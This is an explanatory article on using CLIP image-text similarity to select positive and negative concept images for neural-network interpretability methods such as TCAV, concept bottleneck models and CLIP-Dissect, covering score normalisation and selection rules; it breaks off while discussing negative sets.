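# Using CLIP to choose concept images and build concept datasets for interpretability

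## Why does interpretability need images of a concept, and what does CLIP offer?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network reaches its outputs. Many interpretability methods for image networks use concepts, which are properties or kinds of things that people can name and recognise in a picture, such as "striped" or "wheel". To connect a concept to a network's internals, researchers need pictures that show it and pictures that don't. For a long time, they relied mostly on human annotators for these pictures. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, offers a cheaper source. It turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, so a program can compare any photo with any word and rank a large set of unlabelled photos by how well each one fits "striped".

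Suppose an image classifier labels photos of zebras correctly, and someone wants to know whether it uses the stripes. It could equally use the outline of a horse-like body or the dry grass in the background, since both appear in many zebra photos. The classifier is the target model, meaning the model under study, while CLIP is only a tool for studying it. The target model's weights are millions of unlabeled numbers, so nobody can tell whether it uses the stripes by reading them.

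### Images with the concept and images without it

A researcher can run the target model on a pool of images, called probe images, and record each unit's activation, the number it produces for each image. "Neuron" here means either a single unit or, in a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture), a whole channel, which is the output of one filter at every position. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) uses the word in the same broad sense. A channel produces a grid of values, which can be averaged, for example, to give a single number.

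Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7.3 on a photo of a zebra. We can't interpret that number without seeing the neuron's activations on other images. If they are also high on striped shirts, barber poles and deckchairs, but low on plain shirts and plain chairs, that suggests the neuron responds to stripes. The comparison needs images both with and without stripes, and the striped images need to include things other than zebras, because otherwise the neuron might be responding to zebras instead.

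Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this comparison into geometry. A layer with $m$ neurons gives $m$ activations per image, which makes each image a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. The researcher gathers a positive set (photos of striped objects) and a negative set (say, random photos), runs both through the target model, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two clouds of points with a flat plane:

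$$w \cdot a + b = 0$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted parameters. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the plane and points toward the side with the striped images. It is the concept activation vector, or CAV, for "striped" at that layer. The TCAV score is based on whether the classifier's zebra score goes up when we move a zebra photo's activations slightly along the CAV. Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered to the zebra class in widely used classifiers.

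The CAV represents whatever separates the two sets of images. The procedure never uses the word "striped", so whether that label fits depends on the images. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV, so they retrain each one many times against fresh random images and discard those that give unstable results. This guards against meaningless sets, but it may not catch a set that consistently shows something other than its label. In one check, they used a CAV trained on pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because the CAV had picked up the CEOs' suits and ties along with the job.

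The other main use for concept images is in concept bottleneck models (CBMs), classifiers that first predict a list of named concepts from the image and then compute the class from those predictions alone. A bird CBM, for example, would predict wing colour and beak shape, then use only those predictions to compute the species.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built that bird classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. It needs far more labels than a CAV does, because every training image must be labeled for every concept. Their dataset has 11,788 bird photos and they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, which makes about 1.3 million labels. The labels were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave all crows that label. Hand labels therefore contain errors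 too, which matters when comparing CLIP with them.

### Hand-labelled images and what they cost

Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, is a widely used collection of hand-labelled concept images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled it from five existing datasets of scenes, objects, object parts, materials and textures. Most of the images have labels for individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden covers 1,197 concepts, but very unevenly. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, report an average of 854 sample images per part label, 140 per texture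 label and 38 per scene label.

Bau and colleagues built Broden to name neurons. Their method, Network Dissection, treats each channel as if it were a detector that outlines one concept in the image. For neuron $k$ it finds the activation level that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed, scales the grid of activations up to the size of the image, and marks the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. It then compares this region with the labelled region for concept $c$, $L_c(x)$, over all images $x$:

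$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, the neuron is labeled with the highest-scoring one. Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative results don't depend on this threshold, though it looks lenient.

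The method depends on pixel labels, which people have to make by tracing the outlines of things such as cat legs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes such data as expensive and labour-intensive, but gives no figure in hours or money.

Broden's list of concepts is also fixed, and Bau and colleagues concede that a neuron that responds to a recognisable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Their test with human raters gives an idea of how much this matters. They took neurons of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that people had already found interpretable, and asked raters whether Network Dissection's name for each neuron described the image patches that activated it most. In the last convolutional layer, where more neurons respond to objects and parts, raters accepted 71% of these names, compared with 91% of names written by humans. In the first layer,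 they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues say that Broden's colours and textures supply a good name for only a minority of the neurons in that layer.

The same gap shows up in a network's output layer. Oikarinen and Weng looked at a classifier that sorts photos into 365 types of scene, where the right name for each output neuron is the name of its class. Only 267 of the 365 names appear among Broden's labels, so Network Dissection could not have produced the exact name for the other 98 neurons, however well it worked.

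Adding concepts means labelling more pixels. A later version of Network Dissection replaced the annotators with a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. But as Oikarinen and Weng note, people still have to label the data that trains this model, and the method is still limited to the concepts the model has learned.

For a single concept, it is easier to collect pictures from an image search engine. Kim and colleagues did this to study how a classifier recognised dumbbells, and 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This works well when an analyst has a handful of hypotheses and can look at every picture, but it isn't practical for thousands of concepts or for labelling each image in an existing training set.

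### What CLIP's training rewards

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. No one labelled the images for training. To cover a wide range of concepts, the team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

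CLIP has two networks: an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. Its developers first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of a caption, but this was slow because people write many different things next to a picture. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

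The batch holds $N$ image-caption pairs; Radford and colleagues used $N$ = 32,768. CLIP learns to pick each image's caption from the $N$ captions in the batch, and each caption's image from the $N$ images. It measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. The loss falls as this similarity increases for true pairs and decreases for the roughly 1.07 billion mismatched pairings.

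The loss is older than CLIP. Radford and colleagues trace it to deep metric learning, a field that trains networks to place similar items close together. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, adapted it to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, and CLIP is a simplified version of their method on a far larger scale. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. With equal weight on images and captions, as in CLIP, the loss is

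$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. Training adjusts the temperature $\tau$, a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues kept $\tau$ at or above 0.01. At that value, a caption whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as probable.

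CLIP's loss trains it to tell captions apart. This works well for recognizing kinds of objects. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images that ResNet-50 was trained on. But a concept dataset needs a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains a given part or property, and nothing in the loss corresponds to that judgment.

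Adding the same constant to every $s_{ij}$ leaves both fractions in the formula unchanged. Only differences between similarities count, so training sets no level above which a concept is present. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) describes a variant that treats every image-text pair as a separate match-or-no-match decision and learns an offset, which amounts to a cut-off. But each decision is still about a whole caption rather than a single concept.

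Training also treats a mismatched caption as wrong when it happens to be true of the image. If a batch contains a photo of a zebra at a waterhole and another picture captioned "black and white stripes", training pushes the zebra photo away from that caption. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) hypothesizes that competition between texts amplifies an image's dominant attribute and suppresses others that occur alongside it, and that a single vector for the whole picture captures little about particular regions.

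Matching an image to its caption also usually requires little detail. Among 32,768 captions, the word "zebra" will usually be enough to find the right one, and the stripes add nothing. The encoders would have to register the pattern to tell a photo captioned "striped shirt" from one captioned "plain shirt", but only if both were in the same batch. *SuperCLIP* (2025) argues that this almost never happens for fine-grained attributes such as actions, spatial relations and the states of objects. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in two standard test sets, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Most of the models they tested still matched images with captions almost as well as before. A model can therefore reach a low loss without learning which attribute belongs to which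 object.

Captions also leave things out. Hardly anyone who posts a photo of a bicycle mentions that it has wheels. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) shows that, in the extreme case where no caption names either of two concepts, both have the same optimal text embedding if the image embeddings are fixed, because swapping the concepts leaves the loss unchanged. Real CLIP computes all its text embeddings with one shared encoder, so rare words probably won't have identical embeddings, but CLIP will still tend to separate them poorly. CLIP handles absence even worse, since captions seldom list what a picture lacks. To address this, *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) adds separate loss terms for captions that wrongly deny something visible and captions that correctly state what is missing.

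Any ability CLIP has to recognise "striped" images is thus a by-product of caption matching, and CLIP makes mistakes. It is attractive for interpretability because the list of words and the pool of images no longer depend on each other. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as concept terms (the words or phrases that go into the text encoder), and any unlabelled image collection can serve as the probe images. The CLIP score of an image and a concept term is their cosine similarity. The scores of all pairs form the similarity matrix, which has a row for each image and a column for each term.

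The column for "striped" ranks the probe images, and the top and bottom of the ranking can supply the positive and negative sets for a CAV. To name a neuron, we look for the column that best fits its activations on the same images. Each image's row gives its score on every concept, which is what a CBM needs for training. Lee and colleagues describe CBMs that take their concepts from a knowledge base, a list of common English words, or a language model such as GPT-3.

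## How does CLIP turn a word and an image into a similarity score?

A concept term and a photo go through CLIP's two encoders separately and meet only in the last step, which multiplies their vectors together.

### Encoding a concept term

The usual first step in embedding the term "wheel" is to put it into a template such as "a photo of a {}", which gives "a photo of a wheel". A tokeniser splits this phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adds a marker token at each end. The text encoder, a transformer, computes a vector for each token from that token and the ones before it. The closing marker comes after the whole phrase, so Radford and colleagues use its vector to represent the phrase. They multiply this vector by a learned matrix to project it into the space that text and images share, then divide the result by its length, so the phrase's embedding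 has length 1.

Putting a word in the template "a photo of a {}" makes it more like CLIP's training text, because internet captions seldom consist of a single word like "wheel". Radford and colleagues found that this template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names.

Some words are ambiguous even in a template like "a photo of a {}". ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "a photo of a crane" fits both. In a collection of pet photos, "boxer" is a breed, but the text encoder could just as well place it near athletes. Adding the category to the prompt usually resolves the ambiguity. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) lists such templates for different image collections, including "a photo of a {}, a type of flower" and "a photo of a {}, a type of texture". This is easy for a list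 of 50 flowers but impractical for the 20,000 common English words that Oikarinen and Weng used. "Crane" therefore gets a single vector for both meanings, and the images that score highest in its column may include both construction cranes and birds.

A researcher can also use several templates and average the results. If $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the unit-length embeddings of one term in $K$ templates, the combined embedding is

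$$t = \frac{t_1 + \dots + t_K}{\lVert t_1 + \dots + t_K \rVert}$$

The division matters because the average of unit vectors that point in different directions has a length below 1. For example, the average of two unit vectors 60 degrees apart has length 0.87. Without the division, a term whose embedding varies a lot between templates would get lower scores on every image.

Radford and colleagues gained a further 3.5 points on ImageNet by averaging 80 templates, such as "a bad photo of the {}" and "a {} in a video game". The average depends less on any one style of picture. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with a set of captions for each concept. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), which presents a method for locating concepts in images, uses a single template.

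It isn't clear how much of this carries over to properties, because ImageNet's classes are nearly all kinds of objects. "A photo of a striped" is ungrammatical, and although "a photo of a striped object" and "a photo of a striped pattern" are both reasonable replacements, they have different embeddings and can rank the same probe images differently.

### Encoding a photo

CLIP's image encoders take square inputs of a fixed size, 224 by 224 pixels in most of the original versions. OpenAI's published code resizes a photo until its shorter side is 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. A photo one and a half times as wide as it is high loses a third of its width, a sixth from each side. If a zebra stands at the edge of the photo, the crop can remove it, and the score for "striped" then depends on what is left, which may be just grass.

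Resizing also removes detail. When a photo 4,000 pixels high shrinks to 224, a stripe that was 10 pixels wide ends up about half a pixel wide, so a finely striped shirt may turn plain grey. Researchers can avoid the crop by squeezing the whole photo into a square, which distorts shapes, or by padding it with blank bands, which makes everything smaller. In each case, it makes sense to give the target model the same part of the picture. Otherwise CLIP may score a photo as "not striped" while the target model responds to stripes that were missing from CLIP's input.

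In CLIP's vision transformers, the encoder divides the square image into patches, processes them together and produces one vector for the whole image. As with the text vector, the program then projects this vector into the shared space, using a second learned matrix, and scales it to length 1.

### From two vectors to a score

For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$, the CLIP score is

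$$\cos(x, t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have 512 or more dimensions, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the image vector is (2, 1, 2) and the text vector is (1, 2, 2). Their dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so the score is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. If we first scale both vectors to length 1, their dot product is already 0.89, which is why papers often call the score an inner product.

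Without the scaling step, the score also depends on vector length. In *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scaled their text embeddings but not their image embeddings. This doesn't affect which term scores highest on a given image, but it can change which image scores highest on a given term, because an image with a longer vector gets a larger score at the same angle.

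Real CLIP scores are far below 0.89, even for good matches. *Modest-Align* (2025) scored images against their own captions in four standard datasets, on a scale that appears to be the cosine multiplied by 100. Depending on the dataset, between 91.9% and 99.1% of the pairs scored below 35, or 0.35 as a cosine. The lowest share, 91.9%, was for COCO, where people wrote the captions specifically to describe the photos. *VLURes* (2025) paired images with sentences from the same article and kept an image only if it scored at least 0.15 with one or more of the sentences.

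Most of the useful variation therefore seems to lie between about 0.15 and 0.35. Both sources scored captions or sentences, so the range for single concept terms may differ somewhat. We can learn very little from a score of 0.25 until we know what other images score on the same term. It doesn't mean that an image is 25% striped or has a 25% chance of containing stripes.

### Building the similarity matrix

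For $N$ probe images and $M$ concept terms, the entries of the similarity matrix $P$ are

$$P_{ij} = x_i \cdot t_j$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ the embedding of term $j$. Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect, their method for naming neurons, with ImageNet's validation set among the probe images. That set has 50,000 images, so with 20,000 terms the matrix has a billion entries. At four bytes per number it takes up 4 GB.

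Storing each score in two bytes halves the space needed, but it can make the ranking less reliable because the scores fall in a narrow band. The standard two-byte format can represent only about 1,200 different values between 0.15 and 0.35. If 50,000 images have scores in that range, many will tie, and the order of tied images will be arbitrary.

The embeddings take up much less space than the matrix. With 512 dimensions, all 70,000 vectors fit in about 143 MB. Computing each embedding requires a pass through a large network, whereas computing a score from two embeddings takes only 512 multiplications and a sum. So researchers usually encode every image and term once, save the vectors and reuse them. If someone later wants to add "checked" to the list, the program encodes one new phrase and multiplies its vector with the 50,000 stored image vectors. Radford and colleagues point out that averaging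 over templates adds work only when the terms are first encoded. Encoding 20,000 terms in 80 templates takes 1.6 million passes through the text encoder, but the result is still one vector per term, so scoring takes no extra work.

### Why scores for different terms aren't comparable

A photo that scores 0.22 on "striped" and 0.24 on "outdoors" doesn't necessarily fit "outdoors" better.

Part of the background is the modality gap: CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, describe it with a gap vector,

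$$g = \mu_I - \mu_T$$

where $\mu_I$ is the average image embedding and $\mu_T$ the average text embedding. The gap helps explain why even an image's own caption usually scores below 0.35. Researchers disagree about where it comes from. According to the review in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), one explanation is that the two encoders' outputs already form separate narrow cones before training, and that training fails to bring them together. Later experiments found that neither the starting point nor the variety of the data accounts for the gap. CLIP's loss at least permits it, since only differences between similarities count.

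If the gap lowered all scores equally, we could ignore it. But each term also has its own baseline, which is the mean of its column:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{ij} = \mu_I \cdot t_j$$

A term whose embedding points more toward the average photo embedding will score higher on average. Suppose "striped" averages 0.18 over all the probe images and "outdoors" averages 0.23 (these numbers are invented). The photo from before is then 0.04 above average for "striped" but only 0.01 above for "outdoors".

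Terms also differ in how much their scores vary, so a difference that is large for one term can be ordinary for another. Shang and colleagues scored 13,933 nouns and adjectives on the images of eight datasets. Only about 1,000 terms had a variance above 0.3, and about 4,000 had one above 0.2. These values are larger than cosines would allow because the image vectors kept their original length. Which terms vary most also depends on the images. The rank correlation of the variances was above 0.77 between datasets of common objects, but only 0.3 between a set of animals and a set of electronic devices. A baseline or spread measured on one pool of images may therefore be wrong for another.

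### Centring and rescaling

One correction changes the embeddings before computing any scores. Mean-centring subtracts each modality's average from its own vectors and scales them back to length 1:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i - \mu_I}{\lVert x_i - \mu_I \rVert}, \qquad t_j' = \frac{t_j - \mu_T}{\lVert t_j - \mu_T \rVert}$$

Canizales and colleagues do this to both images and concepts. The averages don't require matching image-text pairs, and *TextME* (2026) estimates them from unpaired samples.

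We can see what centring does to the matrix by leaving out the rescaling and taking the averages over the same images and terms that are in $P$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(x_i - \mu_I)\cdot(t_j - \mu_T) = P_{ij} - r_i - m_j + \bar{P}$$

where $r_i$ is the mean of row $i$ and $\bar{P}$ is the mean of the whole matrix. Subtracting $m_j$ removes the term's baseline. Subtracting $r_i$ lowers images that score well on every term, so centring can change the order of the images within a column. Scores can now also be negative. A negative score on "striped" means that the photo fits the term less well than we would expect from the two averages, which isn't the same as having no stripes.

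Researchers disagree about how well centring works. *TextME* treats centred text and image embeddings as interchangeable. Sato and colleagues had CLIP pick the right class name for each photo, and found that the effect of centring on accuracy depended on the image collection.

They also studied a related correction that moves the two groups of embeddings toward each other along the gap vector, replacing $x_i$ with $x_i - \alpha g$ and $t_j$ with $t_j + \alpha g$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two averages coincide. Small shifts often improved accuracy, but large ones reduced it severely. The new score contains the term $-\alpha\, g \cdot t_j$, which differs between class names, so some names gain more than others on every image. The size of this gain predicted fairly well which names CLIP would choose too often after the shift, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74. In the settings with the lowest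 accuracy, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and on average five class names per collection accounted for 67% of these new errors. Unlike centring, the shift leaves the embeddings with a nonzero shared average, so every class name still has a baseline score, though it differs from the one before the shift.

These experiments compare different terms on a single image, whereas choosing photos of stripes means comparing different images on a single term. Sato and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that second case, though reducing the gap may help there.

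In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that image and text embeddings differ in more than their averages. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each embedding from a few directions in a learned dictionary, on six image-text encoders. Some directions were active only for images or only for text, and removing these closed the gap between the modalities without harming performance. According to them, most earlier attempts to close the gap by shifting the averages made matching between images and text worse. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) centres the embeddings and also adjusts for each modality's standard deviation in every dimension.

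The alternative is to leave the embeddings alone and rescale the columns of $P$. Standardising subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - m_j}{\sigma_j}$$

If "striped" and "outdoors" both have a standard deviation of 0.02, the example photo gets 2.0 for "striped" and 0.5 for "outdoors". Min-max scaling instead maps the lowest score in the column to 0 and the highest to 1:

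$$S_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - \min_k P_{kj}}{\max_k P_{kj} - \min_k P_{kj}}$$

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) prepares CLIP scores for a concept bottleneck model with min-max scaling, using the minimum and maximum from the training images.

Neither formula changes the order of images within a column, so the same photos still rank highest for "striped". The formulas matter when we compare different terms on one image, or when a later step needs the scores for all concepts to be on a similar scale.

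Min-max scaling and standardisation can both mislead. Min-max scaling always gives the highest-scoring image a 1, so in a pool with no ukuleles, a photo of a guitar might get the top score for "ukulele". It also depends on only two images per term, the highest- and lowest-scoring. Standardised scores depend on how common the concept is. If a share $p$ of the images show it, the average standardised score of those images can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This limit is 1 for a concept in half of the images and almost 10 for a concept in 1% of them. A cut-off of 2 for every term would therefore miss most photos of common concepts.

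Min-max scaling each column also leaves the correlations between different terms' scores unchanged. For example, Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" were strongly correlated in a collection of images of cats, dogs and cars.

### Which encoder to use

OpenAI released several sizes of CLIP, and many other groups have trained their own versions. Kuroki and Yamasaki describe ViT-B/16 as the common choice in related work, while Shang and colleagues used the larger ViT-L/14. The number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels, so ViT-B/16 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches. Kazmierczak and colleagues used a version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336-by-336-pixel images and divides each into 576 patches, which should help with small parts and fine patterns.

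Oikarinen and Weng note that CLIP-Dissect can use a better encoder without any other change to the method. But each encoder has its own embedding space and range of scores, so switching means encoding every image and term again and discarding any cut-off chosen for the old encoder.

A larger encoder isn't always better, either. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) varied the sizes of both encoders in models trained on about 12 million image-text pairs. The modality gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew, but accuracy on new classification tasks didn't improve correspondingly, so a small gap is a poor reason to choose an encoder.

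The main alternative to CLIP's loss is the sigmoid loss of SigLIP, which judges each image-text pair separately. Its score looks more like the yes-or-no answer that a concept dataset needs, because a formula turns it into a probability of a match. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) helps to explain what this probability means. SigLIP learns to tell the text that came with image $i$ from texts that came with other images. If there are $\nu$ mismatches for every match, an ideal model would give text $t$ the probability

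$$\frac{R}{R + \nu}, \qquad R = \frac{p(t \mid i)}{p(t)}$$

$R$ is how many times more often the text accompanies images like this one than images in general. If people write "striped" only next to images of striped things, and 1% of all images show striped things, $R$ is about 100 for a typical striped photo. With 32,000 mismatches per match, the probability is then 0.3%, even though the stripes are clearly visible. CLIP's score estimates the logarithm of $R$, up to an unknown constant. Both models learn how likely people are to write a text next to an image, which is only indirectly related to whether the concept is visible.

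Some evidence suggests that SigLIP's scores also change less than CLIP's when the picture is altered. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) took ordinary photos and moved a strip from one side to the other. SigLIP gave the altered photos scores similar to those of the originals, which the paper takes as a sign that the score doesn't reliably reflect meaning. This may not be a fault for concept images, because a striped shirt is still striped after such a shift. The SigLIP and CLIP models tested had also learned from different data, so the loss may not explain the difference.

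*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found almost identical distributions of cosine similarities in SigLIP and its 2025 successor, SigLIP 2, even though SigLIP 2 adds a training objective that compares images with other images. It also found the gap between images and text in both models, so anyone who replaces CLIP with SigLIP 2 still has to centre the embeddings or rescale the columns before comparing terms.

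## How does a similarity matrix pick the most and least similar images?

Each column of the similarity matrix holds every probe image's score on one term, such as "striped", so it shows which images fit that term best. Each row holds one image's scores on every term, so it shows which term fits that image best. CLIP classifies an image by comparing scores within its row, but choosing images for a concept requires comparing scores within a column. Choosing by row can include a brick wall because "striped" is its highest-scoring term, and leave out a zebra because it scores higher on another term.

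### Down a column or along a row

The scores in this table are invented, but they lie in the range where most real CLIP scores fall.

| Probe image | "striped" | "zebra" | "grass" | Row softmax for "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra standing on grass | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.7% |
| Striped shirt | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 99.97% |
| Lawn | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 | under 0.001% |
| Horse in a field | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.2% |
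| Brick wall | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 98% |

In the "striped" column, the shirt scores highest and the zebra second, both much higher than the wall. If we take the top two as the positive set, both images in it have stripes.

The percentages come from the rows. They are softmax probabilities, which turn an image's scores into shares that add up to 100%:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{100 P_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100 P_{ik}}}$$

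The factor of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's developers allowed in training. The zebra photo gets less than 1% for "striped" because "zebra" scores 0.05 higher and so gets 99% of the total. The wall gets about 98% for "striped" because "zebra" and "grass" fit it even worse.

Softmax makes the probabilities for all the terms sum to 1, so a higher probability for "zebra" means a lower one for "striped", even though a zebra is both. Each probability also depends on which other terms are on the list. If we add "brick" and the wall scores 0.29 on it, the wall's probability for "striped" drops from 98% to about 0.01%, although its score on "striped" is still 0.20.

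Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used both readings in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. Their scores come from a learned matrix that starts out as CLIP's text embeddings of the concepts and stays close to them. They read down each concept's column to retrieve its nine highest-scoring images. "Large wings" gave birds and "large buildings" gave architecture, while "a red background" gave a looser match, images with prominent red tones. They also read along each image's row to list its ten strongest concepts. The lists for photos of the sea included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", though neither was visible. To rank the concepts in these lists, they multiplied the image's score on each concept by the predicted class name's score on it, so concepts that go with the word "sea" had an advantage whatever the photo showed.

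### Choosing the positives

The simplest rule takes the $k$ highest-scoring images in the column. It always returns $k$ images, even if the pool contains fewer than $k$ that show the concept. If $n$ images show it, precision at $k$, the share of the top $k$ that really show the concept, can't exceed

$$\min\left(1, \frac{n}{k}\right)$$

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. If only the 50 images in the zebra class show zebras, the top 100 for "zebra" are at most 50% correct, even if CLIP ranks every zebra first. This is still far better than chance, since a random set of 100 would contain a zebra only about one time in ten. But if these 100 images were used to train a classifier, at least half of its positive examples would be wrong. A smaller $k$, a larger pool, or a check that removes the wrong images can fix this.

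When a concept is common, the most similar images may be too alike. If 10,000 images show grass, the top 100 are only 1% of them, and probably the ones where grass fills the frame. A concept vector trained on these images may not work for a strip of grass behind a parked car. Drawing 100 images at random from the top 2,000 gives more variety, but also more images without grass.

*MindSimulator* (2025) gives some evidence on the choice of $k$. Bao, Zhang and colleagues wanted photos of places and bodies to locate the brain regions that respond to them. They used CLIP to assign every COCO photo to one of the target categories by row, and took the photos with the highest probabilities. They then used a model to predict one person's brain responses to these photos, and compared the resulting regions with those known from earlier scans. For places, going from 100 to 1,000 photos lowered the mean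 probability from 0.96 to 0.81 and the accuracy of the regions from 52.6% to 33.5%.

Bao and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how closely the images match the concept. This is plausible for places, but for bodies accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.2% while the mean probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.992. Using more photos also makes the statistical test more sensitive, so more of the brain passes it, which may explain part of the drop. Bodies did best with 300 photos on the F1 score, which also penalises missing parts of a region.

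A fixed threshold accepts every image above a certain score. Unlike top $k$, it can return nothing when the pool has no examples. But baseline scores differ between terms, so one threshold doesn't suit them all. In the table, a threshold of 0.25 correctly selects the shirt and the zebra for "striped". For "grass", it selects the lawn and the horse but misses the zebra, which is standing on grass and scores 0.24.

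Thresholds also work less well for rare concepts. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of the images that show a concept and 1% of those that don't. If 5,000 of 50,000 images show the concept, the threshold accepts 4,500 of them and 450 others, so 91% of the accepted images are correct. If only 50 show it, the threshold accepts 45 of them and about 500 others, so only 8% are correct. A threshold that works well for "grass" may therefore accept mostly wrong images for "ukulele", even if CLIP recognises both equally well.

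Standardising the columns corrects for the baselines. On "striped", the shirt gets 1.28, the zebra 1.04 and the wall −0.38. The wall is below average on all three terms, so it no longer looks like a candidate for any. But the order within each column stays the same, and a cut-off on standard scores can behave much like top $k$. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that a term's scores roughly follow a bell curve. If so, a cut-off of 2 accepts about 2.3% of the images, or 1,140 out of 50,000, whether 50 or 5,000 of them show the concept.

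The last rule compares the term with rival terms on the same image:

$$\text{margin}_{ij} = P_{ij} - \max_{r \in R_j} P_{ir}$$

Here $R_j$ is the set of rivals for term $j$. In the "zebra" column, the horse photo comes second, with a similarity of 0.24. Suppose we add "horse" as a rival, and its similarity is 0.29 with the horse photo and 0.27 with the zebra photo. The margins for "zebra" are then −0.05 for the horse photo and +0.04 for the zebra photo, so a cut-off at zero separates the two photos.

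The margin only works if the concept and its rivals exclude each other. With "zebra" and "grass" as rivals for "striped", the zebra photo gets −0.05 and the brick wall +0.04, so the wall wrongly ranks above the zebra, as it did with softmax. "Plain", "dotted" and "checked" are better rivals, though a photo of a man in a checked shirt and a striped tie would still cause problems. Since the margin compares different terms, it also makes sense to standardise the columns first.

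When there are thousands of terms, a program has to choose the rivals. *CONCORD* (2025), which presents a way to generate small training sets, samples rival categories at random, favoring those with more similar names. This suits categories such as dog breeds, where an image belongs to only one. It is risky for properties, because words that often describe the same picture, such as "striped" and "zebra", may have similar embeddings.

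### Choosing the negatives

A concept vector depends on the negative set as much as on the positive one. We can see this most easily when the vector is just the difference between the two sets' average activations, as in *ConEx* (2026):

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

*FastCAV* (2025) instead takes the average of the positive set and subtracts the average of both sets combined. This changes the vector's length but not its direction.

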